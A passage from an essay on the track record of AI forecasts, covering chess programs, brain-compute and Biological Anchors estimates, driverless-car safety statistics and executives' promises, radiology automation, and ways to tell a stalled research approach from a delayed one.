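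By the late 1980s, people who relied on their judgement were mostly too pessimistic. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way", and Deep Thought beat one ten months later. At the 1989 computer championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players guessed when a program would beat the world champion. Excluding those who answered "never", the average guess was 2005. Levy guessed 2014, twenty years later than the date implied by his own graph.

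Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, first predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 2000. By 1993 he had moved the date to between 2010 and 2020, because he had spent a couple of years on a problem he could not solve. A passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop, sometimes wins the game and sometimes only ties down the pieces that have to defend it. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not search deeply enough to find out. He was probably right about this weakness, but Deep Blue beat the champion four years later. An expert who works on a weakness every day can easily overestimate how much it affects the final result.

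Chess programmers also disagreed about whether deeper search would keep improving play. In 1988, Hans Berliner's Hitech became the first program to pass a rating of 2400, although it was slower than Belle. Berliner and his colleagues concluded from their experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Hsu's group expected a search of 14 or 15 plies to reach a rating of 3400. Deep Blue's results fell between the two forecasts.

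The 1997 version of Deep Blue also had much more chess knowledge than its predecessors. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, and IBM doubled its speed over the following year. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Munakata calculate that the extra speed added only a fraction of a ply, because each additional ply multiplied the work by four or five. They credit most of the improvement to knowledge, such as knowing when the arrangement of the pawns makes a bishop more valuable. Berliner may therefore have been right about search alone on the computers of the 1990s, but his argument did not rule out a machine that combined deep search with better knowledge.

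### The planning fallacy

In 1989, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chips, guessed 1994, eleven years earlier than the average guess. In 1990, he and his colleagues expected their next machine to play its first game in 1992 and to examine about a billion positions a second. Deep Blue examined a fifth as many in 1997. The design was sound, but the work took longer than the team had planned.

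The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in 1979. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in 1994 by asking psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even their average estimate for the worst case, 49 days, was too short. Only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had predicted.

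The usual explanation is that people imagine the steps of their plan and add up the time for each. If a project has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten will is only 35 per cent (0.9^10). The plan also leaves out steps nobody has thought of. When Buehler and his colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting, the students talked mostly about their plans and rarely about past assignments. Students who had to connect their past experience to the new task did not show the optimistic bias.

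Kahneman had made the same mistake. He once belonged to a group that expected to write a school curriculum in about two years but took eight. After the group made its estimate, he asked a member who knew of similar groups how they had done. About 40 per cent had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Armstrong and colleagues call this comparison with similar cases the outside view, and note evidence that it improves predictions in at least some fields.

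The planning fallacy explains Hsu's schedule better than it explains Simon's forecast. Most of the evidence for it concerns people's own tasks, which usually last days or months, whereas Simon was predicting the progress of a whole field. In the same 1994 experiments, people tended to overestimate how long somebody else would take. The chess forecasts of 1989 fit that pattern, since the builder guessed too early and most of the others guessed too late.

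Simon had no record of similar projects to consult, but he could have calculated how fast chess programs would have to improve to meet his date. Going from a rating of 800 to 2785 in ten years required gaining about 200 points a year, which meant searching roughly one ply deeper each year. Without better methods, computers would have had to become six times faster every year, or 60 million times faster in a decade. Moravec estimates that chess machines needed a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore, which took forty years.

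### From computing power to human-level AI

No rating measures progress towards human-level AI, so some forecasters have estimated how much computing the brain does and then predicted when computers that powerful would be affordable.

Moravec started from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written vision programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

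1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec expected machines with human-like abilities to make economic sense once that much computing cost about $1,000, and he extrapolated from the trend in prices that this would happen in the 2020s.

He also attributed AI's long record of disappointment to slow computers. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. As funding tightened and research groups multiplied, each group bought cheaper machines. Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

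In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, and got 20,000 trillion calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this in about 2020, and machines to pass for people in conversation by 2029. His estimate was 200 times Moravec's, but if computers double in power every year, that difference delays the date by less than eight years.

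Their hardware forecasts have had mixed results. A leading graphics card of 2022 cost about $1,600 and performed about 80 trillion basic calculations a second. That roughly matches the figure Moravec predicted for that decade, but it is only about 1/250 of Kurzweil's.

The weakest assumption in both calculations is that suitable software will appear once the hardware is cheap enough. Kurzweil argued, as Armstrong and his co-authors describe it, that AI would improve exponentially because transistor counts, hard drives and network capacity all had. But these are all hardware, and a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right program. Armstrong and his co-authors test such trends by asking whether they would have survived if history had gone a little differently. They think Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test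 quite well, but the arrival of AI does not, because ordinary accidents of history could have made it much easier or harder.

Moravec offered chess as evidence for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue roughly equalled Kasparov using chips that did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of what Moravec thought a brain could do. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brain's power to chess. But he had no independent measurement of the fraction, and a different one would have supported a different estimate.

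### Biological Anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil mostly asked how much computing it takes to run a mind, but training a program that learns takes far more computing than running it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report known as Biological Anchors, which estimated when someone would be able to afford that training.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Cotra's method. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Cotra estimated in several ways how many operations human-level AI would need, and gave each estimate a weight. Some estimates assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain, which would need more training if its tasks lasted weeks or years instead of seconds. The largest counted all the computing done by animal brains throughout evolution.

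She then projected the growth of "effective compute", which combines spending on training, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms. If an improved algorithm reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles. In its simplest form the calculation is

years to target = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(growth per year)

where growth per year is the factor by which effective compute multiplies. According to Astral Codex Ten, the distance to cover was about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12, and Cotra expected growth of about 3.6 times a year. That gives 22 years, or 2042. Her actual median was in the early 2050s, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after a few years.

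Effective compute actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. At that rate, the same formula gives under 12 years, or about 2032. In 2025, John Crox did the calculation properly, using measurements from the research group Epoch AI in Tom Davidson's later version of the model. The new numbers moved Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030.

Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra assumed that they would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 200 per cent. Her main source was a study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown examined a 2012 image-recognition network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. By 2019, researchers could match its accuracy with 44 times less computing. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. Cotra chose a lower figure because she thought progress might be slower on a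 broad ability than on a narrow test, which researchers can optimise for directly.

Later research suggested the reverse. By 2019, matching the 2012 network was easy, and the simplest improvements had already been made. Algorithms improved much faster on the hardest tasks, where there was more left to gain. Chess software had also improved rapidly. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a current chess program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. To make up for the slower hardware, chess software must have improved by at least 48 per cent a year.

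Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Many critics concentrated on her stranger estimates of how much computing human-level AI would need, but her growth rate mattered more. At that rate, a 1,000-fold error in the computing requirement moves the date by about five years, while replacing the rate with the measured one moves it by about ten. The blogger Nostalgebraist, who thought the whole model depended on Moore's law continuing, mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms almost as an aside.

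Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, objected that a new approach might make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, he expected people to find a new one sooner. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such change has happened. In its view, Yudkowsky was right about the earlier date but for a different reason, since the existing approach improved faster.

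The revised date of 2030 has not yet been tested. It rests on a corrected growth rate but the same assumption that enough effective compute will produce human-level AI. Cotra's median looks too late mainly because measured growth was faster than she assumed; nobody has shown that her target has been reached. Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers they cite has a median of 2047.

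Cotra's forecast was too late, partly because she was cautious, although critics have often dismissed forecasts like hers as hype or as wishful thinking by people who hope to live long enough to benefit. If she had used the 68 per cent that Hernandez and Brown measured instead of lowering it to about 30, the simple formula would have given 18 years instead of 22. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated important growth rates as single numbers. The published version gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

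## From a working demonstration to everyday use: self-driving cars and radiology

Deep Blue had to win only one match, but a driverless taxi service has to complete millions of trips with nobody in the car to correct a mistake, and one bad mistake can kill someone. In 1995, two Carnegie Mellon researchers rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for about 98 per cent of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the pedals. They had to steer for the other 50 miles or so, and they couldn't know in advance when they would have to take over. Another 25 years passed before Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, offered the public rides without a driver in part of Phoenix.

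### How many miles show that a car is safe

Human drivers kill many people, but very few per mile. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars were at least that safe.

Suppose the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F. The chance of completing that mile safely is R = 1 − F, and the chance of completing n miles in a row is R^n. A car that is exactly as dangerous as the limit could still pass a test of n miles by luck, with probability R^n. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence must make the test long enough to bring that probability down to 5 per cent. In general, the confidence C after n miles without a failure is

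C = 1 − R^n

and the distance needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95 per cent confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or about −3. When F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, so the distance is about 3 divided by the failure rate:

n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same rule, a demonstration of a hundred miles without a failure shows only that the car fails less often than about once every 33 miles.

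The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, showing this reliably takes about 11 billion miles, and if it is only 5 per cent safer, the requirement rises to 215 billion. By 2015 Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Testers can learn about injuries much sooner, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury is enough to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers in that respect.

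The calculation uses only a car's mileage. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, objected that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. On this view, testers should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had reason to hold. Suppose engineers think a car is equally likely to have one fatal crash per billion miles or one per 50 million. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that it is the safer kind rises from 50 to 87 per cent. If they had started at 90 per cent, it would rise to 98. But the contributor accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one. Developers also keep changing the software, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

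By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the average American rate, driving that far would result in about three deaths, too few for a useful comparison. The comparison is clearer for crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Based on Waymo's figures, its cars were in about three such crashes, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58.

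This is the company's own analysis, although it publishes the data and uses peer-reviewed methods. Its human benchmark leaves out freeways and includes drunk and distracted drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million earlier miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, though they did worse than human drivers in Austin. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The evidence is strong for those roads but weak for roads elsewhere and for snow, which is rare in the five cities in the company's analysis.

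### Why the last failures take the most work

A car that fails once every 1,000 miles gives its engineers 1,000 failures to study in a million miles of testing. They fix the common causes first. When the car fails only once every 100,000 miles, the same million miles produces ten failures, and they may all have different causes. With each tenfold improvement, the engineers need ten times as much driving to find the same number of failures.

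A team that halves its car's rate of serious failures every year needs almost 17 years to get from one every 1,000 miles to one every 100 million. Yet even at the starting rate, a passenger has a 98 per cent chance of completing a 20-mile trip without a serious failure (0.999^20).

In 2025 Waymo's test drivers in California took over from the software 174 times in 3.3 million miles, or once every 19,234 miles. The figures come from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026) compares them with two competitors' results. Drivers for Zoox, which Amazon owns, took over once every 60,682 miles, and drivers for Nuro once every 646. These numbers don't reliably show which car is best, because companies test on different roads and use their own judgement about when to take over. Nuro's figure had been 2,044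 miles the year before, but harder tests can cause such a fall, as can worse software.

Engineers can practise rare situations in simulation or on a test track, but only if they have thought of them or a car has already recorded them. Many of the others are easy for people, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, because they depend on understanding what somebody else is trying to do. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has scored his own forecasts every year since 2018, describes one he met outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at the car to make it back up, and it tried to pass twice more. Eventually it turned round, probably on a remote worker's instruction. Brooks argues that a human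 driver would have seen at once that the truck was not going to move out of the way.

A rare event can also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo told regulators that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area that afternoon and evening. Remote staff could not keep up with the requests, and waiting cars blocked junctions, a problem that a test with one car and one dark light would not have revealed.

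Roadworks are common, but their layouts vary widely. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

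### What carmakers promised

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017 about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true, even late. The table shows some of the best-known promises, including a few later ones.

| Year | Who | Promise | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 |
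| 2016 | Ford | A car with no steering wheel or pedals would work as a taxi in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
| 2017 | General Motors | Its Cruise taxis would operate on a large scale in big cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
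| 2018 | Waymo | It would add up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis within a few years, enough for a million trips a day | It had about 1,500 in May 2025 |
| 2019 | Musk | There would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each |
| 2025 | Musk | Tesla would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year | A month later he spoke of doubling the fleet, to about 60 |

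Cruise was an early leader. In August 2023, California gave it and Waymo full approval to run taxi services in San Francisco. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise was not open with regulators about the dragging, lost its permit and stopped its service. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, shut it down in December 2024.

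Waymo grew slowly at first and then very quickly. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that driverless taxis carried passengers less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, and nearly five million by September 2025. In 2026, Waymo reached about 500,000 paid rides a week across the country. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo served 14 cities by early September. In January, Brooks had thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten by the end of the year. One of the new cities was Denver, which has snowy winters.

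The most detailed figures come from California, which requires quarterly reports. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo completed 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter of 2026 and drove 33.3 million miles. It provided 50 per cent more rides in September than a year earlier. Waymo reported 201 collisions for the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. The count includes any contact, however minor.

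All this driving was still only about 0.04 per cent of the miles that people drive in California. If it grew by 50 per cent a year relative to those miles, it would reach 10 per cent in 13 or 14 years.

If the target is a driverless taxi service in a large city, the early forecasts were wrong about the timing, and Brin was off by only about three years. Most executives, however, promised more than such a service.

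### Does remote help mean the promise is unmet?

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he agreed that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, but he does not count his forecast as wrong because people still help the cars.

Brooks argues that when executives made their promises, "self-driving car" meant a car that needed neither a driver on board nor a remote driver giving it instructions. Many people expected to own one. Engineers call a car "level 4" if it can drive this way within a limited area and in suitable weather, and "level 5" if it can do so anywhere. Waymo's cars look like level 4 to an outsider, but they rely on human advice when they get stuck. Brooks concludes that the companies have delivered less than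 they promised but still call it self-driving.

He also thinks the help weakens the business case, since the point of removing the driver was to save on wages. Waymo needs people to do work that a taxi driver does as part of the job. It needs remote staff, cleaners and people to plug the cars in, and through an app called Honk it pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

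The usual reply is that the cars do the driving and rarely need help. Tesla has told California's regulators that remote operators are a safeguard for unusual situations, such as an unexpected road closure, and that the whole industry uses them. Brooks writes that the cars are believed to need help every few miles. Hubbard's data suggest a much lower rate for Waymo, with 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, or one every 206 miles and about four per 100 rides. That total may leave out questions that remote workers answer without the car stopping.

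Staffing figures also support the reply. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any one time, half of them in the Philippines. Brooks cites an outside estimate that Waymo's fleet had 1,836 cars in August 2025. Even at that size, Waymo would have one agent on duty for every 26 cars, whereas an ordinary taxi firm needs a driver in each car.

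Brooks is right that nobody has delivered the car executives described in 2017. But by his standard, a company could carry millions of passengers with one remote worker for every hundred cars and still have failed. For forecasting road deaths or the number of jobs for taxi drivers, the amount of help matters more than whether there is any. The best evidence for Brooks's side is that the amount of help per mile is not obviously falling. Waymo's cars in California made 4.9 assistance stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so the company's need for helpers grew in step with its driving.

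### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo and Tesla are taking different approaches to driverless taxis, and one may face a technical barrier while the other is only delayed. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The company maps each city in detail and opens one area at a time. Tesla uses cameras and a neural network trained on video from its customers' cars, and it aims to drive almost anywhere without detailed maps. If this works, it will be much cheaper than Waymo's approach, and Tesla could turn many existing cars into taxis with a software update.

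Musk argues that cameras must be enough because people drive with their eyes. This is a good reason to think driving by sight is possible, but it does not show that the cameras and computers in Tesla's cars can do it. In 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving, but in January 2025 Musk said the company would have to replace the computers in many older cars whose owners had paid for the self-driving software.

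Extra sensors can help because one can detect an obstacle that another misses. If cameras and lidar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it once in 100 million times. In practice their mistakes are not fully independent, since heavy rain affects both. Tesla's engineers have to get the same reliability from cameras alone.

Tesla's results so far fit either explanation. Its Austin service, which had about 30 cars with an employee in the front passenger seat of each, had at least seven accidents by October 2025. Musk had said the service would reach six more metropolitan areas, including Phoenix and Miami, by the end of that year, but it reached none of them. In mid-December there were reports of Teslas driving in Austin with nobody on board, but paying passengers still had an employee with them. Brooks thinks Tesla is not on a path to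 a real service.

Outsiders have little data to check this with. In California, Tesla uses the kind of permit that a limousine company holds, which does not require the safety reports that Waymo must file. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* quotes a state official as saying in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there. Without failure rates over time, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars are improving steadily from a low level or have stopped improving.

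Waymo has shown that it can run a driverless taxi service, but cost could still be a barrier. It has to pay for sensors, maps and remote staff, and in the third quarter of 2026 its cars in California drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a passenger. If Waymo cannot make money, driverless taxis may stay in a limited number of cities.

### Hinton's forecast for radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years. He then added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that nobody on stage disagreed.

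Gans separates this statement's prediction from its advice. The prediction was about reading images, and as of 2026 it looks fairly good. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance.

In a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, Kristina Lång and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or one with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read the rest, with the program marking suspicious areas. The AI procedure detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual one, with hardly any more false alarms. The radiologists also did 44 per cent fewer readings, though at least one of them still read every scan.

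Programs that do well in one hospital can do worse in another. In 2018 John Zech and his colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it rated the first as more likely to have the disease 93 per cent of the time on new images from the same hospitals, but only 82 per cent of the time on images from a third. Networks could also identify the hospital an image came from almost perfectly. Since pneumonia was much more common at one of the first two, a network could improve its score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. Developers have since used more varied data, but a hospital still has to check that a program works on its own scanners and patients.

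Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists turned out to be bad. Training takes about five years after medical school, so doctors who had already started would have kept qualifying until about 2021. If nobody had started after them, and careers last 30 years, there would now be about a sixth fewer radiologists.

Hospitals have instead wanted more radiologists. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists earned an average salary of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the American government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

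### Why automating a task does not replace the job

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work. Radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs, take tissue samples and teach. A study in Vancouver, published in 2013, found that they spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images.

The number of radiologists that hospitals need is roughly

radiologists = cases per year × hours per case / hours worked per year

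Suppose AI halves the time radiologists spend on images, which makes up 36 per cent of their work. Total time per case falls by 18 per cent, so each radiologist can handle 22 per cent more cases (1 / 0.82). If the number of cases also grows by 22 per cent, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Even if AI did all the image reading, the other 64 per cent of the work would remain, and each radiologist could handle only 56 per cent more cases.

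Demand can easily grow that much over a decade or two. The population is ageing, and older people need more scans. Faster and cheaper reading can also lead doctors to order scans they would previously have skipped. According to The Decoder, Hinton now says he was right about the general direction, but that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

The same formula would give fewer jobs if AI became able to do most of the other tasks, or if demand stopped growing.

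Hospitals have also adopted the software more slowly than its accuracy would suggest. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48 per cent of respondents were using AI, up from 20 per cent in 2018. By mid-2025, American regulators had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices with AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. But most of these programs do one narrow job, such as spotting bleeding in the brain, so covering everything a radiologist looks for would require a hospital to buy, test and connect dozens of them. Insurers usually pay for a doctor's reading and often pay nothing extra for the software.

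Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a doctor involved. When radiologists sign reports, their insurance covers mistakes. If a program worked alone, the hospital or the manufacturer would have to accept the risk, and a single fault could harm patients everywhere it was used. The software can also increase a radiologist's legal risk. In an experiment published in 2025, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who had missed something when they learned that an AI program had spotted it.

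Carmakers face a similar choice. Tesla requires owners who use its driving software to watch the road, which lets it argue that they are responsible for a crash. A company that removes the driver can no longer make that argument, so it has a reason to wait for much stronger evidence of safety than it needed to sell the software as an aid.

Brooks thinks forecasters often go wrong by assuming that new ideas, large-scale use and changes to the wider economy arrive at the same speed. Radiology supports his view, because some of the remaining delays have little to do with how well the software works. In 2022 the company Oxipit won European approval for a program that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. In the United States, federal rules still require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, however accurate the software is.

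## Signs that separate a stalled approach from a delayed one

Approaches that work can also miss their predicted dates, though people often take a missed date as proof that an approach cannot work. Chess programs fulfilled Simon's forecast thirty years late, but they kept improving throughout. Anyone deciding whether to keep funding an approach needs evidence that would look different for a stalled approach than for a delayed one.

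### How much a missed date shows

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change somebody's mind. It works on odds:

odds of a barrier afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | barrier) / P(evidence | no barrier)

Suppose an observer gives even odds that an approach faces a technical barrier, and the forecast date then passes without success. A barrier would have made the miss certain, but suppose that 70 per cent of forecasts for approaches without a barrier also miss, because forecasters underestimate the work. The odds of a barrier are then 1 to 0.7, or about 1.4 to 1, so the miss raises the probability of a barrier only from 50 to 59 per cent.

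Now suppose the approach gets ten times the computing power and data, and its performance does not improve. If that result is 80 per cent likely under a barrier and 20 per cent likely under a delay, the odds of a barrier multiply by four and its probability rises to 85 per cent. If performance improves instead, the probability falls to 26 per cent.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often each result occurs, and their ratio matters more than either number. An observer who relied on missed dates alone would need about five in a row to reach 85 per cent, even if the misses were independent. Misses are rarely independent, because a forecaster who underestimated the work once will probably do so again, as Lenat did with Cyc. The observer therefore learns less from each further miss.

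### More resources and harder problems

The tenfold test works because extra resources should help an approach that is only delayed. A common way to describe this uses the error rate:

error = F + c × R^(−a)

Here R is the resources used, c and a are constants, and F is the floor, the error that remains however large R becomes. Suppose two approaches both have an error of 20 per cent, the target is 5 per cent, and each tenfold increase in resources halves the part of the error above the floor. If the first approach has a floor of 2 per cent, its error falls to 11, then 6.5, then 4.3 per cent, which meets the target. If the second has a floor of 15 per cent, its error falls to 17.5, then 16.3, then 15.6 per cent, and it can never reach the target because its error stays above 15 per cent.

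According to Moravec, AI researchers mostly failed to add computing power between 1960 and 1990, so the disappointing results of those years are a poor test of what more computing would do.

Researchers can also loosen the restrictions on a simplified problem one at a time and record how quickly performance drops. This lets them measure whether early success carries over to harder versions of the problem, instead of assuming it does, as in the first-step fallacy. Suppose a program misidentifies 5 per cent of words with a vocabulary of 100. If each tenfold increase in vocabulary adds five percentage points, the error at 20,000 words is about 17 per cent, and engineers can roughly estimate how much improvement they still need. If each tenfold increase triples the error, it reaches 45 per cent at 10,000 words, and the early success depended mostly on the small vocabulary.

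### What an obstruction rules out

A theorem or strong argument can show that an approach has stalled without any measurements, but only if it covers the methods people are using and rules out something the target requires. Readers of *Perceptrons* wrongly applied theorems about networks with one adjustable layer to networks with several. In speech recognition, an argument covered the methods exactly but was harmless because the target didn't require what it ruled out.

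### Fixes that work elsewhere

Every approach runs into trouble, and its supporters adjust it in response. In 1970 the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good adjustments from bad ones. He thought scientists work within research programmes, each with a core of assumptions that they protect by adjusting everything else. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away known problems.

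Astronomy has an example of each kind of adjustment. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

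In AI, the equivalent of a new prediction is a case the programmer has not seen. If a team adds a hundred rules, each to fix a sentence the program got wrong, and the error rate on new sentences stays the same, each rule worked only for the sentence it was written for. Testing on new cases makes Lakatos's criterion measurable, but the results are comparable only if everyone uses the same test.

### Grind or insight

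It also matters whether the remaining work needs a new idea. Armstrong and colleagues, who drew the distinction between grind (work that needs no new idea) and insight, treat it as a matter of degree. They consider a forecast based on grind more trustworthy only if somebody has made a good case that no new idea is necessary. Most forecasts that rely on Moore's law simply assume that none is. Armstrong and colleagues consider the plan to scan a human brain and simulate it one of the few that make the case convincingly.

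One practical check is to ask the people doing the work to list the remaining steps and estimate how much work each will take. They can do this for a step like "record ten times as many speakers", but researchers could not have done it for the item on Rosenblatt's list about training networks with more layers, because nobody knew what the work would involve.

### Pierce's letter

Speech recognition is a good test of these signs because well-informed people declared it hopeless more than once. In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, attacked the field in a letter to an acoustics journal. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's obituary of a leading speech researcher, quotes the letter at length. Pierce wrote that the field attracted funders much as schemes for extracting gold from the sea did. He complained that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment",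 and that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little.

Pierce also made a serious argument that people guess much of what they hear from their knowledge of the language and the topic, rather than identifying every sound. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises his example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. That conclusion is about a barrier, but his abstract, reproduced in slides published by IEEE (2021), makes a claim about delay by describing general-purpose speech recognition as "far away".

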